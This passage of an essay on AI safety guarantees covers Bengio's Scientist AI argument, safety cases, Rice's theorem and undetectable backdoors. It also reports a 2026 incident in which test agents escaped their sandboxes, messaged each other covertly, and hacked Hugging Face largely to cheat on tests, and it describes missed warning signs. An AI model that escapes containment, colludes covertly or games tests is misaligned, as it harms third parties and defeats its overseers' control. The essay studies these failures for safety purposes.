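The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues consider a predictor used as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that could gradually harm 100 users, with 100 critical moments in each user's conversations. To allow all of this harm, the guardrail would have to underestimate the danger 10,000 times. If 1% of predictors made each mistake and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all of them would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

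The paper offers this only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But the illustration is misleading because one network answers all 10,000 questions. A predictor that has learned to overlook emotional dependence will probably overlook it for every user. If one predictor in a million had that fault, the dangerous share would be at least 10⁻⁶. The same kind of common-cause failure undermines layered safeguards, but here it affects many answers from one system.

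An appendix gives a geometric version of the argument, in which a predictor's errors are a direction in a space with one dimension for each independent way of being wrong. Suppose that there are a million dimensions, that 10,000 of them matter for the harm, and that a predictor is dangerous if at least 2% of its squared error lies in those 10,000. If all directions are equally likely, the average share is 1%, and the chance of reaching 2% is below 10⁻⁸⁴⁹ by the paper's formula. No one has checked whether harmful errors lie along directions in which the loss hardly changes. If they do, according to the appendix, the chance can be much higher, because many predictors differ in those directions.

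For C_bad, the argument is that training contains no signal towards dangerous predictors, so they would become more common only if they happened to share some feature that training favours. Researchers could look for such features by comparing predictors with the same loss and checking whether anything the training algorithm uses, such as the gradients, helps identify the dangerous ones.

If networks that plan well also predict well, training could favour planners for their accuracy, even if it never rewards the effects of an answer. Whether those planners would have goals of their own is a separate question, which the lack of a direct reward does not settle.

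R_shell is especially hard to measure in the low-loss bands where training ends. A random network almost never predicts as well as a trained one, so researchers who sampled random networks would find practically none in those bands. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching narrow loss bands for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not prove it.

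They also offer a simpler result for anyone who doubts that C_bad is small. If the predictor approaches the posterior as training continues, and a guardrail based on the exact posterior would be safe enough, the system becomes safe enough in the limit. This result needs neither factor, but it gives no guarantee for a predictor after a finite amount of training.

### What the argument leaves out

In its announcement of the paper, LawZero (2026) describes the argument as "not an absolute guarantee". The theorem covers only goals that arise within the predictor. Bengio and colleagues exclude:

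- people who deliberately use an honest predictor to cause harm
- honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation
- adversarial queries and prompt injection
- agents built on top of the predictor
- several predictors that interact
- hazards that the available data do not reveal
- a prior or dataset that someone has designed so that even the correct posterior leads to harm

Suppose a new industrial solvent gives off a poisonous gas, but nothing in the data suggests this. The posterior will assign a low probability to the solvent being harmful, and a predictor that matches the posterior will count as safe. The theorem defines harm by the posterior rather than by what actually happens, so it does not rule out this error.

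The exclusion of agents matters because LawZero presents the predictor as a way to monitor them. A safe predictor would be a useful component of a system that includes agents, but the argument for its safety does not cover the whole system. *AI Safety* therefore treats the predictor's judgements as one control among several, alongside independent verification. Misuse is also a practical concern. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports that Bengio, although newly optimistic about a technical solution, warns that even a safe method could do harm in the wrong hands.

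### Objections and replies

Bengio and colleagues raise several objections to their own design, including that a network could develop a hidden optimiser, an internal process that pursues a goal while giving answers that look honest. They reply that the source of dangerous behaviour does not matter, because a hidden optimiser would have to underestimate risks in a coordinated way to cause the harm, and a network that does this already meets the theorem's definition of dangerous. The definition does cover this case, but the reassurance still depends on both factors being small.

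A predictor might also contain information that its answers do not reveal. Researchers call the problem of extracting it "eliciting latent knowledge". In the proposed design, the Explainer has to state its reasons in sentences, the predictor has to give each sentence a probability, and training penalises probabilities that contradict each other. A plausible but false reason should therefore increase the loss. Bengio and colleagues accept that this is only a partial solution, since a network may contain information that it never expresses in words. The check is also weaker when the predictor answers without the Explainer, as it might have to when used as a guardrail with little time to respond.

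Exact Bayesian inference is impossible at this scale, so every real predictor will be an approximation. Users can allow a margin for error. If the estimates are never off by more than half a percentage point, a guardrail can keep a risk below 1% by releasing answers only when the estimate is below 0.5%. But choosing the margin requires knowing how large the error can be, and the paper assumes that the error shrinks with more computation without showing how large it is at any stage.

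Bengio and colleagues add that approximation errors do not give the predictor a motive to steer events. That is reasonable for a predictor used alone. But an agent whose actions the predictor checks can search for its errors and exploit them, even if they are scattered and serve no aim of the predictor's, just as a planner can exploit errors in a world model. The 2024 paper raised the problem of how to stop an agent from learning such loopholes, and the 2026 theorem does not solve it. The new design offers some protection against prompt injection, because a sentence such as "ignore your instructions" enters the predictor only as a record that somebody wrote it.

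Another difficulty is that predictions can change what they predict. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) pointed out that an AI system confined to answering questions still affects the world through its answers. The paper assumed that the system wanted to escape, and one of its remedies was to restrict the system to a short list of safe answers. Bengio and colleagues instead hope to train a system that never develops a desire to escape.

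They handle the effect of an answer by treating its release as an action whose consequences the predictor can forecast. A released probability *q* should still be the predictor's estimate after allowing for the release:

*q* = Q(*y* | *x*, the system releases *q*).

Publishing a forecast of whether a bank will fail can change the bank's chance of failing. For example, a low forecast might keep depositors calm and leave the chance at 2%, while a high one might make them withdraw their money and raise it to 95%. Both 2% and 95% would then be accurate forecasts, so the code around the predictor has to choose between them by a rule that people can inspect, such as preferring the less harmful outcome. If a high forecast would instead prompt a rescue and a low one would not, there may be no accurate forecast, and the code can publish the one closest to the resulting chance of failure or none at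 all.

This keeps the choice out of the predictor's weights, but someone still has to make it. A rule of always choosing the less harmful forecast would steer events, but the steering would be open and probably beneficial.

LawZero claims that the design involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety. The argument supports only the narrower claim that making a predictor match the posterior more closely also leaves less room for deception. A guardrail can still be too cautious to be useful, as the slot-machine experiment showed.

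### From the argument to a working system

The 2026 paper contains no experiments, and LawZero was still developing Scientist AI later that year. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that it would use computing resources donated by NVIDIA to train and evaluate core components of the system. In November, Be Giant said researchers were still building it.

According to TRT World, Bengio believes a guardrail has to be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, and LawZero aims to demonstrate the method so that others will pay for training on the scale of the leading models. The design rules out starting from an existing language model, because that model would already have learned to imitate people. A developer would have to convert an enormous collection of text into the new format and train from scratch.

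To test the approach with less compute, Bengio and colleagues suggest taking an existing language model and training it further with the new data and loss. If the resulting model were more honest or reasoned better than an ordinary one, that would be evidence for the approach. This would not test the argument for a small R_shell, because that argument concerns networks that start with random weights.

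## Arguments over whether a large model can have a meaningful guarantee

Nobody has yet produced a bound that is both sound and low enough to show that a large language model is safe in general use. Proponents of guaranteed safe AI argue that society needs such bounds. Some critics answer that they are mathematically impossible, and others say that a bound only moves the uncertainty into its assumptions.

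### The argument that guarantees are necessary

Tegmark and Omohundro gave *Provably Safe Systems* the subtitle "the only path to controllable AGI". The argument for such a claim has three premises:

1. Tests cannot exclude rare or concealed failures.
2. Some AI systems could cause harm so great that society should accept only a very low probability of it.
3. Only a guarantee based on an explicit model of the world can show that the probability is that low.

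If all three are true, nobody should run such a system without a guarantee of this kind.

The premise about tests is well supported, since showing that a failure rate is very low takes billions of tests without a failure, and some models can detect when they are being tested. Tests can still show how often a simple part fails, such as a switch that cuts an agent's network connection, and an engineer can use that figure in a larger argument about the system's safety.

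The acceptable probability of a disaster depends on values as well as facts. If an event would kill all 8 billion people, a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of it amounts to 800,000 expected deaths a year, and a 1 in 1 million chance amounts to 8,000. These figures support a strict limit, but they don't determine what it should be. They also matter only if an AI system could cause such an event, which some people doubt.

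OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, accept part of this premise. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they think society should decide how far AI may exceed human intelligence. They propose that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set capability threshold. The thresholds would be based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and on other evaluations. Perplexity measures ability, so this proposal does not set a maximum acceptable probability of harm.

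The weakest of the three premises is that only a model-based guarantee is sufficient. A developer can sometimes show that a system lacks the means to cause a harm. For example, a program that only predicts protein structures cannot talk anyone into a fraud. For more capable systems, the main alternative to a model-based guarantee is a safety case.

### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries used such arguments before AI developers took an interest in them. The writer of a safety case starts with one claim about the whole system and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. The writer must also explain why the smaller claims together establish the larger one.

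Suppose a company wants to show that training an agent will not damage any computer outside the company. Its safety case might include these claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The agent rarely tries to leave its test environment | Records of earlier runs, and tests that tempt it to leave | The agent may recognise the tests |
| An agent that tries to leave cannot get out | A proof about the isolating software, and attacks by a red team | The proof may omit a connection |
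| Staff will stop an agent that gets out before it does damage | Timed drills, and the monitor's measured detection rate | The agent may act faster than the staff |

In principle, such a mixture of evidence can establish a very low probability. If at most 1% of agents try to leave, at most 1% of those get out, and staff fail to stop at most 1% of those that get out, at most one agent in a million does damage. The calculation doesn't require the safeguards to fail independently, because each percentage applies only to agents that have already got past the previous safeguard. But this also makes the later percentages hard to measure, because the agents that get out are likely to be the most capable, and staff would have few of them to practise on.

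A safety case could therefore meet a strict risk threshold without a complete mathematical model of the world. A proponent of guarantees could fairly reply that the company still assumes its claims cover every way damage could occur, which amounts to an informal world model. The remaining dispute is then only about how formal the model has to be. The two approaches are also compatible, since a safety case can include a formal proof.

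A safety case can also give false reassurance. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The people who prepared its safety case had judged it acceptably safe, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that they had widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway". Feakins and colleagues, who include specialists in safety assurance, see significant limitations in alignment researchers' work on safety cases for AI.

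### What OpenAI proposes for training

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

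The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the technical guidelines. Developers would:

- check the training tasks, and penalise models that exploit faults in them
- track whether models recognise tests, and set levels that block further progress
- hide a model's written reasoning from the automated graders, so that training does not teach it to disguise its reasoning
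- attack their own containment with versions of the model from the current training run
- store records of the agents' actions where nobody can alter them
- monitor agents as they work, and automatically pause a run before it causes harm

The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would have to approve a run, and staff would record their objections beforehand. These requirements concern evidence and procedure, and none sets an upper bound on the probability of harm. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a model inside or outside the company.

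Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, judges in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that full implementation would be "miles ahead" of current practice. But he does not think it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also wants an attempted breach to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. That would give the company in the example above more data, because attempts are more common than escapes.

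By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), and had signed agreements with four outside assessors whose work is meant to complement them. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that one of them, Apollo Research, will assess four claims:

1. Training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions.
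2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not provoke subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

The claims depend on one another. If a model can hide its reasoning, a clean record of internal use and clean tests are much weaker evidence, so the value of Apollo's other findings will depend partly on its findings about detection. Apollo plans to publish its conclusions and list the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable.

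### What Rice's theorem rules out

Critics who think guarantees are impossible sometimes appeal to a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Their argument is:

1. Whether a program is safe depends on what it computes.
2. No algorithm can decide such a property for every program.
3. A guarantee for a large model would require such an algorithm.

Rice's theorem concerns computable functions, including partial ones, which give no result on inputs for which the program runs forever. Let S be a set containing some, but not all, computable functions. Then no algorithm can always finish and correctly answer, for every program, whether the function that program computes belongs to S.

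For example, no checker can always determine whether a program ever outputs 95. Given any program M and an input, one can write a new program that runs M on that input, discards the result and then outputs 95. The new program outputs 95 exactly when M finishes, so such a checker could also determine whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo et al., 2025) uses Rice's theorem to show that no procedure can decide, for every AI model, whether it is aligned. A guarantee for a large model does not require such a procedure. The developer needs a proof about one system, and can choose a design that makes the proof possible. The paper reaches the same conclusion, and proposes building AI systems from operations that already have proofs and requiring every system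 to stop after a finite number of steps.

A language model with a fixed maximum input length has finitely many possible inputs, so a checker could in principle try them all, but this would take too long. An agent that can run code and keep unlimited notes is closer to the programs covered by Rice's theorem, but its developer can limit its memory and running time.

A verifier can also work within the limits of Rice's theorem by returning "not proven" when it can't establish that a program is safe. Compilers for many programming languages do something similar when they reject any program that might try to add a number to a word, even if the faulty line would never run. Rice's theorem implies that a sound verifier that always finishes must reject some safe programs, but not that it will reject the program the developer wants to use.

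### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Cryptography presents a more serious obstacle. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir consider a company that hires a dishonest contractor to train a classifier. The contractor adds a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the classifier's answer by slightly altering the input. They prove that an inspector with a realistic amount of computing time cannot detect such a backdoor in two main settings:

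| What the inspector can examine | Classifiers covered | Cryptographic assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to any inputs the inspector chooses | Any classifier | Secure digital signatures exist |
| All the weights and the training data | Those trained by a method called random Fourier features | A certain problem involving noisy equations is hard to solve |

A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. If a backdoor responds only to inputs with a valid signature, finding such an input by trial is as hard as forging a signature. Much of the internet's security relies on forging signatures being infeasible.

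The theorems assume a malicious trainer, so they do not show that ordinary training creates hidden triggers. The result for an inspector with full access does not cover the transformers used in today's language models. In 2024, Kalavasis and colleagues extended the idea to deliberately obfuscated networks and to language models, under further assumptions.

These results limit even a verifier that is allowed to reject safe models. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a contractor can make a classifier that appears to resist small changes to its inputs, although every input has some small change that will fool it. A sound verifier must never certify this classifier as resistant. If the verifier were also fast and often certified the honestly trained version, its verdicts would distinguish the two, which the theorem rules out. A fast, sound verifier with no more information than the inspector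 must therefore reject nearly all honestly trained classifiers too.

The company could avoid this dilemma by training the classifier itself, or by requiring the contractor to prove that he followed agreed training steps and used random numbers that someone else supplied.

It may also be possible to remove a backdoor without finding it, as *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2024) shows for some kinds of task. As a simplified example, suppose the correct answers follow a rule *f* for which *f*(*x* + *r*) = *f*(*x*) + *f*(*r*), in arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock. A model is right on 99% of inputs, but *x* may contain a trigger. The user picks a random number *r*, asks the model about *x* + *r* and about *r*, and subtracts the second answer from the first to get *f*(*x*). Each question on its own is a random input, so the chance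 that either answer is wrong is at most 2%. Repeating this with 15 random numbers and taking the most common result lowers the chance of error to below one in a billion.

The defence works whatever the backdoor looks like, but only if the correct answers follow a known mathematical pattern. Nobody knows such a pattern for good medical advice or safe computer code.

In the 2025 paper *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch, Goldwasser and colleagues prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some language models no efficient filter can distinguish certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. They conclude that filters outside a model cannot be enough to make it safe. The result shows only that such models exist. It also does not rule out a filter that blocks many harmless prompts, such as a gatekeeper that lets nothing through without a proof.

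### The argument that a guarantee only moves the uncertainty

Other critics accept that proofs are possible but deny that they make anyone better informed about the real world. Their argument is:

1. Every guarantee about a system in the world depends on assumptions.
2. Nobody can prove that those assumptions are true.
3. The doubt about the assumptions is at least as great as the doubt that the guarantee removes.

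Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, adds that a verifier also needs verifying, so the chain of checks never ends. Engineers can make this problem small by using a short proof checker that many people have examined, but they cannot do the same for assumptions about people or equipment.

Proponents generally accept the first two premises. Bengio and colleagues even describe how their design for Scientist AI replaces one problem with another. Machine learning systems often fail because the conditions of use differ from those of training. The design defines safety relative to the posterior that the predictor is trained to match, so the developer only has to solve the optimisation problem of bringing the predictor close enough to that posterior. This does not settle whether the posterior recognises the relevant dangers.

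How much doubt a proof removes depends on the assumptions it needs. A proof that payment software sends money only to listed accounts replaces doubt about billions of weights with doubt about the list and the equipment, which an auditor can check. A proof that a chatbot never harms its users would need assumptions about how people react to what they read, and nobody understands those reactions much better than they understand the chatbot. In either case, the overall bound has to allow for the remaining doubt.

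### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was running tests with some safeguards switched off to measure the hacking abilities of several models. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the sandboxes were supposed to keep the agents off the internet, and most agents were supposed to have no contact with one another. Agents got round both restrictions, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, largely in an attempt to cheat on their tests.

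METR, which evaluates AI systems, worked with Redwood Research to investigate the agents' behaviour. In August METR reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

OpenAI had not published a quantitative guarantee for these tests, so the incident does not refute one. But anyone trying to prove that the tests were safe would naturally have assumed that the agents were isolated, and because they were not, the proof would not have applied.

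The same error would have undermined a statistical bound. The usual calculation treats test runs as independent, but these agents shared discoveries and continued one another's work across separate runs. OpenAI says this raised their abilities well beyond what any single agent might have achieved.

Formal verification might have prevented only part of the problem. In May, agents began leaving each other notes through a shared internal service that OpenAI had given them access to for a different purpose. According to OpenAI's technical report, this did not require a security flaw. Even with a correct proof that the service enforced its permissions, the agents could still have left notes, because the mistake was in the permissions. The agents later exploited real software flaws, and formal verification might have prevented some of those.

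### Whether people can monitor and repair an assumption

Defenders of guarantees reply that once an assumption is written down, people can watch for signs that it is false and repair it. OpenAI had several chances to do this before the attack, as its two accounts show:

| Date in 2026 | Warning sign | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July response did not realise how significant this was |
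| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to a test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Staff found that someone had taken control of the shared service | OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual use of internal credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

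Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise concludes that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. Monitors detected trouble, but the people responsible did not treat the alerts as evidence that isolation had failed. A safety case might have helped by stating that the tests were safe only while the agents could not communicate, and by naming someone to stop the tests if that proved false. However, staff under pressure can ignore a document as easily as an alert, so the incident does not show that a safety case would have worked.

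Outsiders know less about the early warnings than about the attack. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which leaves out May and June.

The July repair also shows a limit of this reply, which is that changing a system's surroundings does not remove what it has already learned. OpenAI closed the routes it had found, but the main model in the incident had trained while unauthorised communication was possible. The day after the tests resumed, its agents had found another way to communicate.

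Speed also matters. OpenAI noticed the suspicious activity 11 days after agents regained internet access on 8 July. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI has since built a control that can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of an instruction. This would help greatly once somebody has noticed a problem, but it would do almost nothing to shorten an 11-day delay in noticing one.

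On 20 September a model in training got around the network isolation again and gained limited internet access, so the assumption had failed again despite extensive repairs. This time OpenAI responded by stopping the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It now trains frontier models without live internet access, has teams of its strongest models attack the containment, and says that developers should not rely on sandboxes alone.

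Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in their account of that year's Singapore conference, write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. They want companies to have stronger incentives to use those methods. They also conclude that preventing harm is not enough and that society has to prepare for failures. The reply about repair therefore works best for harms that society can survive and learn from, and would not help after an irreversible disaster.

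### Mathematics, evidence and acceptable risk

Some of these disputes have a mathematical answer. Critics who claim that Rice's theorem prevents a proof about one chosen system are mistaken. The results on backdoors are proven, but they rest on unproven cryptographic assumptions. A harder question, still open, is whether a large trained network has any useful safety proof short enough for a computer to find.

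The disagreement between Dickson and Ammann over world models is mostly empirical. A working guarantee for a real electricity grid would support Ammann's view, while repeated failures because the models left things out would support Dickson's. Apollo's claims about subversion are also empirical.

Further evidence would not settle the disagreements about acceptable risk. The security researcher Sean Heelan and Mowshowitz, who quotes him, could agree on the exact probability that a training run would damage another company's computers and still disagree about whether to allow it. Heelan objects that OpenAI treats its training as something that must go ahead while it tries to minimise incidents. He thinks a company should train its models this way only if it can guarantee that it will not interfere with public infrastructure or other businesses, and that the difficulty of giving that guarantee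 is the company's problem. Mowshowitz would accept some expected damage if OpenAI could easily pay for it and did, but he thinks the case may be very different if the damage could be catastrophic. Altman and Brockman emphasise competition, and want common standards so that companies can keep developing more capable models without putting those that take more precautions at a disadvantage.
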